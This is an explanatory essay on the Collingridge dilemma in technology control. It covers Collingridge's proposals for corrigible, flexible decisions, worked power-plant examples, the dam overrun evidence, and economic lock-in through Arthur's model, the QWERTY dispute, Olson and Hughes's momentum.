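# The Collingridge dilemma: why technologies are hard to control early and late, and how far this applies to AI

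## What does the Collingridge dilemma say?

The Collingridge dilemma is that a society can easily change a technology while it is new, but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, other technologies, investments and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, described the dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. It is now a standard reference in technology assessment, the field that informs policymakers about the consequences of new technologies, and it often appears in writing on AI policy. "Control" here means society's control over a technology through laws, standards, taxes, bans or design changes.

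Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car. In 1908, as Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in gasoline, the dependence on a fuel that will run out, or the effects on social life. These harms are now well known, but removing them means altering fuel supplies, roads, towns and jobs together. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how well societies have managed such dangers, dates the discovery that car exhaust causes photochemical smog to the 1950s, more than forty years after 1908.

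Collingridge wrote that in a technology's early stages, when society can still control it, people know too little about its possible harms to justify restricting its development, but once "these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Later authors quote this sentence, which is on page 19 of the book. He called the problem the dilemma of control, and others named it the "Collingridge dilemma".

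### Collingridge and his cases

Collingridge worked in the Technology Policy Unit of Aston University in Birmingham and was active from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. Ernest Braun, a physics professor at Aston, had turned to technology policy in 1973, some years before Collingridge's book, according to *Ernest Braun 1925–2015*, an obituary by the ITA, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' institute for technology assessment. *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls Collingridge a historian of science. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, treat him as an important contributor to science and technology studies, the social science of how technologies come about and what they do. Croy reads him as a philosopher whom philosophers have mostly left to the social scientists. His philosophy came from Karl Popper, who held that people can never prove a theory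 right and learn by finding errors. Collingridge applied this idea to decisions.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Collingridge's dilemma rests mainly on experience from the 1960s and 1970s with nuclear power, which he thought showed the problem at its worst, and with the major sources of air and water pollution. It also draws on the longer history of the car. Genus and Stirling add system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle, which he studied in his 1980 book and later work. Most of these are big, expensive projects with long lead times and their own infrastructure. Such projects tend to be hard to change late, so extending the dilemma to technology in general needs a separate argument. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) raise a related worry that the case studies date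 from the 1970s and earlier, and the way science turns into products has been changing since.

### The argument in steps

Collingridge began from two conditions that must both hold if a society is to avoid a technology's unwanted effects. People must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it so as to avoid them. The trouble is that the two conditions seldom hold at the same time. He never laid the reasoning out formally, but it comes to this:

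1. While a technology is new, nobody knows its harmful effects well enough to justify controlling it.
2. Control needs that knowledge.
3. Once the technology is in wide use, its harmful effects become known.
4. By then, control is costly and slow.

Conclusion: at no point in the technology's life is control both well founded and easy.

Apart from the claim that control needs knowledge, these claims are empirical, and any one of them can be false for a given technology while the others are true.

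People are not always ignorant of a technology's effects early on, because a new machine may do harm in a familiar way. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many effects of a novel technology involve flows of energy and material that chemists and engineers already understand, such as fumes from burning fuel or waste from a factory. Regulators can estimate those effects before the technology spreads. Croy similarly argues that people in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the gasoline car.

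Wide use does not always reveal the harm, either. Chemists did not link chlorofluorocarbons to the loss of stratospheric ozone until the 1970s, when the compounds were already in commercial use. In the 1990s, researchers found that some organic chemicals already known for building up in animal tissue also disrupted hormones, and at much lower doses. A society in this position is worse off than Collingridge supposed, because the technology is entrenched and the society still lacks knowledge of its harms. Serious reactor accidents pose a similar difficulty because they are so rare that most operators will never learn from one.

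Late control is much harder for some technologies than for others. Nuclear power and civil aviation are complex and expensive, but their dangers come from a limited number of plants and standardized aircraft run by competent organizations, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules for them in principle. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts both as successes of risk management for these reasons, though it concedes that a few decades without many deaths may be too short a test for rare disasters.

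The claim that control needs known effects is partly practical, because a lawmaker who has never heard of smog cannot write a rule against it. But it is also a judgment about how much evidence a restriction requires, and people can choose to require less. In the early 1970s, for example, some experts feared that organisms altered by the first recombinant DNA experiments, which spliced genes from different sources, might spread catastrophically. Others thought the fear was unfounded. Nobody had shown any harm, but the research stopped while scientists assessed the risk, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules.

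The list leaves out two assumptions. The first is that early control is easy. The conclusion stands without it, but any advice to act early depends on it, and Liebert and Schmidt find it notable that Collingridge took science to be much easier to control than the market. The second is that there is no useful middle period. Suppose K is the date by which people know enough about a technology's harms to justify acting, and E is the date after which changing it becomes expensive. Collingridge claims that K falls after E. If K falls before E, there is a window in which society knows enough to act and can do so at low cost, so the dilemma does not arise. If K falls after E, the size of the problem depends on how long the gap is and how fast the cost of change rises during it.

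Knowledge of a technology's effects and the cost of changing it both grow gradually, so the early and late stages have no sharp boundaries. Liebert and Schmidt complain that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late". Croy thinks many if not most technologies are in a middle period, when people can predict some effects fairly well and others hardly at all. If so, whether a particular technology is caught in the dilemma has to be determined case by case.

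### How strong a claim it is

Collingridge's "prediction horn" and "control horn" are now commonly called the *information problem* and the *power problem*. The information problem is that people cannot know a technology's harmful effects well enough before it is widely used. The power problem is that by the time they do know, change is costly, slow and opposed. The word "power" can mislead, because lobbying is only part of the difficulty. *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019) does include politics, summarizing Collingridge as holding that a widespread technology is costlier to change, provokes more debate, and gives defenders of the status quo an unfair advantage in that debate. But the mechanism Croy emphasizes in the book is that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one requires changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and it would slow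 change even in a society where everyone agreed on what to do.

Collingridge thought that control was fairly often impossible, but his general claim about late control was only that it is costly and slow. His sentence on page 19 opens by calling control difficult and "not rarely impossible". Genus and Stirling, like many who quote it, replace those last words with an ellipsis.

His statements about knowledge vary in the same way. The most often repeated version, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), is that the need for change "cannot be foreseen" while change is easy. In a passage on page 16, which Liebert and Schmidt quote in a companion paper, *Towards a prospective technology assessment* (2010), Collingridge makes the more careful claim that people cannot identify the harms early with enough confidence to justify disruptive controls. On this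 version, early warnings are possible and may even be correct, but it is hard to get anyone to act on them.

The milder versions are easier to defend. Croy recasts the argument as a formal dilemma in which the attempt to control a technology fails either way. This is tidier than the original but also stronger, since an attempt can be costly and slow without failing. Coal-fired power, for example, is deeply entrenched, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that yearly US deaths from respiratory illness due to it fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, as controls tightened. Late control worked at least in part, though only after many people had died. The article concludes that history refutes the extreme reading, on which adequate control is impossible, but leaves the tension between knowledge and control in place. Collingridge would probably not have objected, since,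 as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* notes, he never claimed that the dilemma was insurmountable.

### Three ideas it resembles

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Larry Downes presented a popular version in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, which contrasts exponential change in technology with incremental change in social, economic and legal systems. Adam Thierer, a Mercatus Center policy analyst who is wary of early regulation, argued in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) that the dilemma merely restates the pacing problem, while stressing its social causes more and implying that early control is the solution.

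The Collingridge dilemma seems to be distinct from the pacing problem, in which law lags behind technology. Faster lawmaking would fix the lag, but lawmakers would still not know enough about a new technology to regulate it well. A parliament able to pass a law in an afternoon would still not have known in 1908 what to put in a law about cars. Legislation can also lag behind a technology whose dangers everyone understood from the start. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which deals with AI policy, distinguishes the two ideas and treats the pacing problem as something that makes the dilemma worse.

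The precautionary principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty, whereas the dilemma describes a predicament. Under the strong form of the principle, which Thierer attacks, society should curtail or forbid an innovation until its developers prove that it will do no harm. Under the much weaker form in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Both forms get around the dilemma by reducing how much people must know before they control a technology. Thierer believes that many scholars who invoke Collingridge want precaution under another name, and he may be right about some of them. Collingridge himself considered early prediction hopeless and instead recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply.

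The Collingridge dilemma resembles technological determinism only superficially. Determinism, in Sally Wyatt's definition, which Thierer uses, is the belief that technology develops by its own logic, independently of social forces, and then determines how society changes. Liebert and Schmidt see how the dilemma could lend support to this view. If society can steer a technology neither early nor late, the technology might as well be running by itself, and they compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. But for Collingridge, a new technology could still take many forms, and an old one is rigid because people have invested in it, built other things around it and acquired reasons to defend it. Those are social causes, which determinism in Wyatt's sense excludes from its account of how technology develops.

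### A famous sentence from a neglected book

Most of *The Social Control of Technology* is an attempt to answer the dilemma, but few of the people who cite the book seem to have made much use of the answer. Genus and Stirling concluded this from a review of the literature on "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy that wants scientists, funders and the public to consider the effects of new technology while it is still taking shape. Writers in this field cite Collingridge constantly, mainly for the dilemma itself and, in more detailed accounts, for the idea that decisions should be easy to correct. Genus and Stirling find much less interest in his treatment of dogmatic experts, the hidden costs of very large projects, or the way generous forecasts of demand help create the demand they predict. They read one field closely and did not count citations, so their evidence cannot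 show how economists or lawyers have used the book.

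## How did Collingridge propose to keep technologies controllable?

Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to foresee a technology's harms, so he looked for ways to keep established technologies easy to change. Croy explains that most earlier attempts to escape the dilemma had focused on the information problem, in the hope that better forecasts would let society act in time. Collingridge focused on the power problem instead, because failing to foresee a harm matters much less if society can still change the technology quickly and at little expense once the harm appears.

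### Deciding under ignorance

Collingridge's objection to forecasting was also an objection to the standard theory of rational choice, in which a decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a value and a probability, and picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Bayesian versions, which Collingridge attacked, let people use their own degrees of belief as the probabilities. He argued that people choosing a new technology are making a *decision under ignorance*, in which they do not know all the possible outcomes and so cannot assign each one a probability. For example, a planner in 1908 could not have assigned a probability to smog from car exhaust, because nobody yet knew that exhaust could cause it.

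Collingridge took from Popper the view that error is unavoidable in decisions, as it is in science, so it is sensible to look for errors. He called the opposing view, that only a fully justified decision is rational, "justificationist". According to Genus and Stirling, the justificationist view puts decision-makers under pressure to hide how little they know.

His other main influence was Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist who doubted that governments could plan comprehensively. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) compared two ways an official might set policy on inflation. A thorough official would rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then compare every possible policy, including the abolition of markets. A more ordinary official would aim for stable prices, keep one or two other goals in mind and ignore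 the rest. Lindblom thought policy develops in something like the second way. Administrators mostly consider small departures from what they already do, a method he called "successive limited comparison", according to Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*. He also expected the groups with a stake in a policy to keep adjusting to one another, which would prevent some of the worst mistakes of central planning.

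Collingridge adopted both small steps and mutual adjustment. In *The Management of Scale* (1992), he wrote that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, with a veto for each. According to Genus and Stirling, he also concluded that society ought to avoid decisions it cannot take incrementally.

### Four qualities and their tests

A *corrigible* decision is one whose mistakes people can discover and correct quickly and cheaply, and whose mistakes do little damage in the meantime. To test for corrigibility, suppose that the decision is wrong. How long would people take to notice? What would the mistake cost them until then, and how much time and money would the remedy take? (AI researchers also call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Collingridge was writing about decisions and technologies.)

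*Controllability* is the same idea applied to a system that someone has to steer. Collingridge pictured a controller who monitors the system and adjusts its settings, with each adjustment taking time to work. The system is easy to control if the controller can respond to an error quickly and loses little performance before the response takes effect. The measure is *control cost*, the cost of remedying a decision that proves mistaken. Where nobody can estimate this in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a wrong choice then wastes less money. He does not use this term entirely consistently. In a passage that Croy quotes, he writes that controllability usually has to be paid for by "high control costs", apparently meaning the cost of making a system adjustable in the first place.

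*Flexibility* means keeping future options open. The test is what else people could do if they had to abandon the technology, and how soon. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions can revise their decisions about AI, makes this test stricter. An alternative counts as feasible only in relation to a particular decision, a stated level of service, the resources at hand and a deadline. For example, a rival supplier that needs five years to take over is not a feasible alternative for an office that has to switch within one year.

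A technology is *insensitive to error* if people can find and fix a mistaken choice quickly, and if that choice leaves them only slightly worse off than the correct one would have.

Collingridge treated making decisions corrigible, keeping systems controllable and keeping options open as the same advice. The advice is attractive because people can follow it without knowing what will go wrong. When a power company approves a plant, it knows roughly how long construction should take and how much money it would lose by closing the plant early. It can also learn from similar decisions about other technologies. Collingridge even wrote that flexibility is "to be judged from the system itself", without information about how the system will interact with its surroundings.

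Collingridge wanted people to keep monitoring a technology for as long as they could debate it, even after it had become entrenched, and to accept that they might sometimes have to reverse a deep commitment. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) objects that, in practice, flexibility is often reduced to periodic evaluation. A review every two years corrects nothing unless someone has the authority to act on it. *Who Can Change Course?* suggests checking this by tracing a particular concern from the person who raised it to a named decision-maker, then seeing whether practice changed where it should have. An audit office provides a possible route for such a concern, but its existence does not prove that anyone uses it.

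### One large plant or twenty small ones

A hypothetical power company expects to need up to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of new capacity. It can build one 1,000 MW plant at £1m per MW, or up to twenty 50 MW units at £1.2m per MW. The small units cost more per MW because they lack economies of scale, but the company can add them one at a time and stop when it has enough capacity.

| Demand | One large plant | Small units | Cheaper choice |
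|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | £1,000m | £1,200m for 20 units | Large plant, by £200m |
| 600 MW | £1,000m | £720m for 12 units | Small units, by £280m |

Flexibility therefore costs £200m if demand is high and saves £280m if it is low. The saving depends on short lead times as well as small size. If the company had to order all twenty units at once, it would spend £1,200m whatever the demand, and the large plant would be cheaper in both cases.

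A conventional analyst would ask how likely high demand is. If its probability is *p*, the small units cost £720m + £480m × *p* on average, which equals the large plant's £1,000m when *p* is about 58%. The analyst would therefore recommend the large plant if the company thinks high demand is more likely than that, and the small units otherwise.

Collingridge would instead have compared the plants by how much a mistake costs and how quickly the company can correct it. With the table, the company's decision depends on whether it picks, say, 50% or 65%, and it has no good basis for choosing. The table also includes only the two futures that somebody thought of. Suppose that inspectors find a dangerous flaw in the design, or that a much cheaper source of power appears. If this happens after the third small unit, the company has spent £180m and can stop. If it happens after the large plant opens,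 the company has spent £1,000m. Collingridge's comparison therefore favors the small units, but this depends on when the mistake comes to light. If the flaw takes fifteen years to show, the company may have twenty faulty units to repair instead of one faulty plant.

### How much flexibility is worth buying?

A defender of probabilities can reply that standard decision theory already rewards flexibility. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) proves that the option with the highest expected utility is also the least "brittle", its term for the opposite of one kind of flexibility. For example, if the power company thinks the two levels of demand are equally likely, the small units cost £960m on average, and the company would choose them on expected cost alone, without any special rule about keeping options open. But the proof starts from a given set of outcomes with a probability for each, and Collingridge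 denied that people choosing a new technology have either. The proof therefore supports using probabilities where they can be estimated from experience, as they may be for next year's electricity demand, but it gives no guidance on outcomes that nobody has thought of.

Croy's objection is harder to answer. Flexibility costs money, and without some ability to predict, nobody can say how much of it to buy. In 1908, people could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because they had neither the foresight nor the instruments. Mistakes are certain to happen, but if they are rare or trivial, an expensive capacity to correct them is a waste. Croy also criticizes the advice to keep options open, arguing that every decision closes some options and opens others, always leaving a practically infinite number. People need *desirable* options, which they cannot identify without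 some idea of the future.

Despite this objection, Collingridge's tests are still useful for ranking technologies by how correctable they are, though they can't determine how much extra to pay for a more correctable one. The power company can see without a forecast that the small units are easier to correct. But it can't learn from the plants alone whether that is worth £200m, because the answer depends on demand and on everything else that might go wrong.

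Croy's own proposal is more modest. When people know very little, they should develop several alternatives and make sure that some are corrigible. This also avoids a danger that Liebert and Schmidt describe in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, that a society taking Collingridge's criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether.

### What stands in the way

Collingridge gave several reasons why companies and governments keep choosing technologies that are hard to correct, even though correctable ones are so useful. One is entrenchment, in which a technology becomes harder to control as more things come to depend on it. Some of the other obstacles he named arise before anything has been built.

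Competition can reduce variety instead of increasing it, because firms and countries often compete to reach the same imagined future first. They then put their effort into improving one line of technology and stop asking whether it is the right one. Twenty companies refining the same design give society much less choice than twenty companies developing different ones.

He called another obstacle the *hedging circle*, and his main example was the planning of electricity supply:

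1. Planners forecast growing demand and, to be safe, forecast generously.
2. Most of the supply comes from large central plants. These take years to build, so planners cannot respond quickly if demand outruns supply.
3. Planners therefore worry about shortage much more than surplus, and treat the cost of error as the cost of failing to meet the forecast.
4. They build more large plants.
5. Consumers adjust to plentiful power, for instance by installing electric heating.
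6. Demand grows. The forecast looks correct, and the planners start again.

To planners in this circle, energy efficiency and small local plants look risky because they might leave the country short of power. But planners fear shortages so much partly because large plants are slow to build. If they could add capacity in a year or two, they could correct a low forecast cheaply and would have less reason to forecast high. Demand also does not always rise to meet a high forecast, and when it doesn't, planners are left with plants that nobody needs. Most long-range US energy forecasts made between 1950 and 1980 were too high, partly because forecasters did not foresee how much more efficiently Americans would use energy after the oil embargoes of the 1970s.

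Experts can make such errors harder to find. Collingridge thought that technical experts tend to be too optimistic, too narrowly technical and too close to the large organizations that commission their work. Genus and Stirling list three arrangements that protect experts from criticism: unequal funding for different sides of a dispute, secrecy rules, and a few people dominating a field, as when one authority's findings in the 1930s led to a mistaken safety threshold for lead. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and wanted their claims open to challenge. He saw nothing wrong with experts acting as advocates and did not want to replace them with neutral ones. He also hoped that opposing experts could move closer together by appealing to shared values, which helps only when they have some.

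His last obstacle is scale. Collingridge looked for four signs of an inflexible technology, all present in nuclear power: a long lead time, large units, a high share of capital in its costs, and dependence on specialized infrastructure. Each makes mistakes more expensive, because a long lead time delays the discovery of an error, large units put more money behind each decision, capital already spent is hard to recover, and specialized infrastructure may have no other use.

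Later evidence on large dams is consistent with this. In *Big Is Fragile*, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016) studied 245 large dams built between 1934 and 2007 in 65 countries. The dams took 8.6 years to build on average, and three out of four went over budget. The average overrun was 96%, but the median was only 27%, because a minority of dams had very large overruns. Planners typically expected benefits worth 1.4 times the costs, and for 47% of the dams the overrun alone was large enough to wipe out that margin. The same was true of 14% of sampled road projects and just over half of sampled rail projects. The study did not compare the dams with small alternatives, so it does not show that small plants would have supplied the same power or water for less.

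One of the dams, Yacyretá, shows both the hedging circle and the problem of scale. Argentina and Paraguay began building it in 1973 and fully completed it 38 years later. The World Bank's auditors, whom Ansar and colleagues quote, wrote that the Bank's appraisal had overlooked the risk that demand would grow more slowly than expected, which "proved to be of paramount importance". They added that the Bank had several times had a good case for stopping before the main works were too far along. So building continued even though people had discovered the mistake while they could still limit it.

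A technology can, however, show few of Collingridge's four signs of scale when it is new and still become entrenched. The car, his own illustration of the dilemma, is small, fairly cheap and quick to build. A planner who applied the four signs to the cars of 1908 would have found little to worry about, except perhaps their dependence on roads. Cars became entrenched later, because of what people arranged around them.

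### Urgent problems

Small, reversible steps suit a society that has time to learn from them. Croy suggests that a less flexible approach may be at least as reasonable when the goal is pressing, as in the race to the moon or the search for a cure for AIDS, because flexibility takes time and money. Genus and Stirling see the same difficulty with climate change, which seems to call for rapid change on a very large scale. Collingridge's vetoes could add to the difficulty, because groups could use them to block corrections as well as mistakes.

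Some dangers also leave little room for learning from error. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* gives the example of large-scale quantum computers, whose core capabilities could undermine the protocols that now keep data secure. Adapting the computers afterward would not fully remove that risk, so someone has to anticipate it. Collingridge had hoped to do without this kind of anticipation.

Collingridge could reply that small steps need not be slow. Lindblom argued in 1979 that a quick series of small changes can transform a situation sooner than a rare big reform, according to Travelwest's briefing for transport planners, *Incrementalism or muddling through* (2020). Genus and Stirling accept that small steps can add up to radical effects, but think this only partly resolves the tension. The reply works best where each step is useful by itself. A twelfth 50 MW unit produces power even if nobody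 builds a thirteenth, but Ansar and colleagues observe that a dam that is 90% complete is worth no more than one that was never built.

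## How do economic interests and infrastructure make a technology hard to change?

Technologies become entrenched for both economic and political reasons. Changing a technology becomes more expensive as equipment, skills and other technologies come to depend on it. People who would lose from a change can also block it, even when it would be worth its cost to society. Collingridge's example of the car involves both problems, since refineries and filling stations are expensive to replace and their owners have good reason to resist change.

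Economists use *lock-in* to mean that a market stays with one technology because each adoption makes the next more attractive. Other writers use the word more broadly. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues, 2009) connects Collingridge's dilemma to lock-in from dedicated infrastructure, economies of scale, user habits, established policies and lobbying. These make change harder in different ways, and some last much longer than others.

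### Money already spent and parts that must fit

A technology becomes hard to change partly because money already spent on it can't be recovered. Suppose a power company can build a plant that produces electricity for £45 per megawatt-hour (£15 for construction and £30 for running costs) or a cleaner one that produces it for £50. If people know in advance that smoke from the first plant will do £10 of damage per megawatt-hour, the cleaner plant is the better choice by £5. If they find out after the first plant has opened, the £15 has already been spent. Keeping the plant then costs £30 plus £10 of damage, while replacing it costs £50, so society does better to keep it. Building the first plant has raised the damage needed to justify the cleaner one from more than £5 per megawatt-hour to more than £20.

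Nobody in this example has lobbied or behaved foolishly. The effect fades because the plant eventually wears out and the company has to choose again. In *Path Dependence*, a survey of how past choices constrain economies, Puffert calls durable equipment the most trivial reason why old choices persist.

Technical interdependence can keep a design in use long after the original equipment has worn out. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a gauge that comes from a coal tramway near Newcastle where George Stephenson worked before he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. No track or rolling stock from that time is still in use. But track and wheels wear out at different times, so each new length of track has had to fit the existing wheels, and each new set of wheels the existing track. Many engineers would choose a broader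 gauge if they could start again, but they don't think the gain would repay the cost of conversion. Spain has a stronger reason to convert, since its tracks don't match those of France, but the estimated cost of $5 billion has deterred it.

Changing one part of a system can also disrupt parts that nobody meant to change, which then have to be fixed. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes how shipbuilders disturbed ships' magnetic compasses when they replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors. The compass errors mattered more as naval guns gained range, because gunners relied on the compass to aim. Inventors had to develop the gyrocompass, which magnetism doesn't affect.

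A technology with many uses may become entrenched in many places separately. Rafols and colleagues follow titanium dioxide nanoparticles from a chemical company to tile makers, builders and households. Firms at each stage can make their own commitments to the material, so regulators have no single place where they can reverse its adoption.

### When each sale makes the next one easier

A technology often improves as more people adopt it. Engineers learn from experience, and users can share files, parts or know-how with more people. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how these increasing returns can lock a whole market into one technology, even if every buyer chooses sensibly.

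Arthur, an economist then at Stanford University, imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Half of the buyers, the R-buyers, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, the S-buyers, for B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each takes whichever technology offers the higher payoff that day. With simple numbers, where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, the payoffs are:

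| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | 10 + n(A) | 8 + n(B) |
| S-buyer | 8 + n(A) | 10 + n(B) |

At first, R-buyers choose A and S-buyers choose B. S-buyers switch to A once 8 + n(A) is greater than 10 + n(B), which happens when A leads by more than 2. From then on everyone chooses A, and each sale adds to its lead. Likewise, if B leads by more than 2, everyone chooses B. Until then, each buyer is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. On average, one technology reaches a lead of 3 after nine buyers, and nobody can predict which one from the buyers' tastes.

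Lock-in takes longer if the payoffs grow more slowly. Puffert gives a version in which they rise by one for every ten adoptions. Lock-in then requires a lead of more than 20 adoptions, which takes about 440 buyers on average.

Suppose a government discovers a harm from A and wants people to buy B instead. An S-buyer gets 8 + n(A) from A and 10 + n(B) from B, so the subsidy has to exceed A's lead minus 2. For an R-buyer, it has to exceed the lead plus 2. If the government subsidizes only the S-buyers, the R-buyers keep choosing A and the lead stays roughly the same. To reopen the market, the government has to subsidize every buyer until the lead falls to 2.

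| A's lead | Subsidy per S-buyer | Subsidy per R-buyer | Average total cost of reopening the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 52 |
| 100 | 98 | 102 | 5,047 |

The subsidy per buyer grows with every sale, and the total cost grows roughly with the square of the lead. A government that acts when the lead is 100 pays almost a hundred times as much as one that acts at 10. The power problem arises in this model even though no one lobbies for A or owns it.

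Arthur presented an earlier version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), where he pointed out that subsidies are also a clumsy way to keep two technologies in use. A small subsidy to the losing technology achieves nothing, while one large enough to work may drive out the winner. He suggested that a government could instead pay for people to try promising technologies that few have adopted. That would preserve the variety Collingridge wanted, though officials would have to guess which technologies were promising.

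Puffert cites nuclear power as a possible real case. According to the economist Robin Cowan, the light-water reactor became the dominant civilian design because engineers could adapt it from submarine reactors and Cold War governments wanted to quickly show a peaceful use for nuclear technology. Engineers then learned so much from building light-water reactors that the design remained the sensible choice for each new plant. Cowan thinks other designs might have been better with as much development, but none received it, so the claim is hard to test.

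Many technologies don't behave like this. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use up the good sites. Arthur also noted that if the benefits of wider adoption level off, competing technologies can share the market.

### The dispute over QWERTY

People's skills can hold a technology in place even after the equipment has become easy to change. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made famous among economists. The inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival makers soon had designs that didn't jam. But when touch typing arrived late in that decade, teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the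 layout, which gave new typists more reason to learn it.

By the 1890s, manufacturers could fit a different keyboard cheaply, but retraining a typist was still expensive, so they adapted their machines to the typists. QWERTY survived even after the equipment cost of changing had fallen to almost nothing. David noted that the Apple IIc computer had a switch that instantly changed its keyboard to the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s.

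Whether keeping QWERTY was a costly mistake depends on how much better the alternative was. David repeated a report that the US Navy had retrained typists on the Dvorak layout in the 1940s and would have recovered the cost within ten days of their return to full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found almost none that QWERTY was inferior.

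The *Reason* magazine article *Typing Errors* (1996) describes serious flaws in the Navy's study of the Dvorak keyboard. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%, while eighteen retrained on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Navy compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which hid much of the QWERTY group's early improvement. Dvorak, who held the patent and was the Navy's expert on such studies, reportedly ran the experiment himself. The US government tried his keyboard again in 1956 and within months decided to keep QWERTY, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

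Ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY at 2% to 6%, and the design expert Donald Norman estimated it at about 10%. Puffert concludes that switching would probably not repay its cost, though history has left typists with a slightly worse keyboard than they could have had. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, disputes even this small disadvantage, finding that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient solutions to the problems of their time. The case is good evidence that skills can preserve a standard for a century, though it gives little reason to think the standard does much harm.

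Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the theory. In Arthur's second example, all buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer, and its value rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 to the first buyer, but its value rises by 3 for every ten. Each buyer in turn chooses A, although B would be better for everyone after about thirty adoptions. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that anyone who owned B and understood these numbers could profit by preventing the mistake. The owner would have to offer a discount of about 6 to the first buyer and about 3 to the eleventh, but none from the twenty-first on. Higher prices later would recover the loss.

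Companies do think ahead in this way. Eric Schmidt, once chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said the company launched its Java software on the basis of Arthur's ideas, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*. But a company that understands lock-in may use it to establish its own product, even if it isn't the best one.

Liebowitz and Margolis consider lock-in a market failure only if people knew of a better option and could have adopted it at a reasonable cost, but didn't. They exclude choices that turned out badly for reasons nobody could have known, because the people who made them did as well as they could. They found no proven example of such a failure. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David replied that such critics had misread what the theory of path dependence implies for policy.

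On this point the critics' argument barely weakens the Collingridge dilemma, because they set aside the cases that concerned Collingridge. Their remedy also depends on an owner who profits from the better technology. An inventor can charge typists for a faster keyboard but can't easily charge a city for cleaner air, so competition is much less likely to correct a technology whose harms fall on people who neither buy nor sell it. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their conclusion to private markets and say that less is known about other settings.

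### Who defends an established technology?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson concluded that small groups with a lot at stake organize much more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a restriction on some technology would save ten million people £5 a year each and cost five companies £4 million a year each. The public would gain £50 million a year and the companies would lose £20 million. But £5 is hardly worth an afternoon of writing letters, and each person would get the benefit whether or not they wrote any. Each company, meanwhile, could spend nearly £4 million a year to stop the restriction and still come out ahead.

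Olson's argument applies more strongly as a technology spreads. When the technology is new, its makers may have little money and few customers to defend. Once it is established, they have profits to protect and can use them to pay for lobbyists, while the companies that would make the alternatives may not exist yet.

Government policies can also create groups that defend a technology. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued that people who benefit from a policy plan around it and organize to keep it. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), he compared attempts to cut public pensions under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. American Social Security, which dated from 1935 and had tens of millions of recipients, survived largely intact. Thatcher's government made deep cuts in 1986 to Britain's earnings-related state pension, which had begun only in 1978 and had so far paid out little.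 A subsidy or license for a technology can have the same effect, because the companies that receive it hire staff and build plants expecting it to last.

The historian Thomas Hughes combined these influences in his idea of technological *momentum*, which he developed in a 1983 history of electric power. He observed that a growing system gathers companies, government agencies, professional societies and schools with a stake in its survival, as Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains. An engineer who has trained for years to run one kind of power station has a personal reason to want more of them. Hughes also counted laws as parts of a technological system, according to The New Atlantis (2015). Growing systems also tend to absorb their surroundings. Simon Fraser University's *Momentum* gives the example of large companies that buy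 their smaller suppliers and try to control their own workers' unions.

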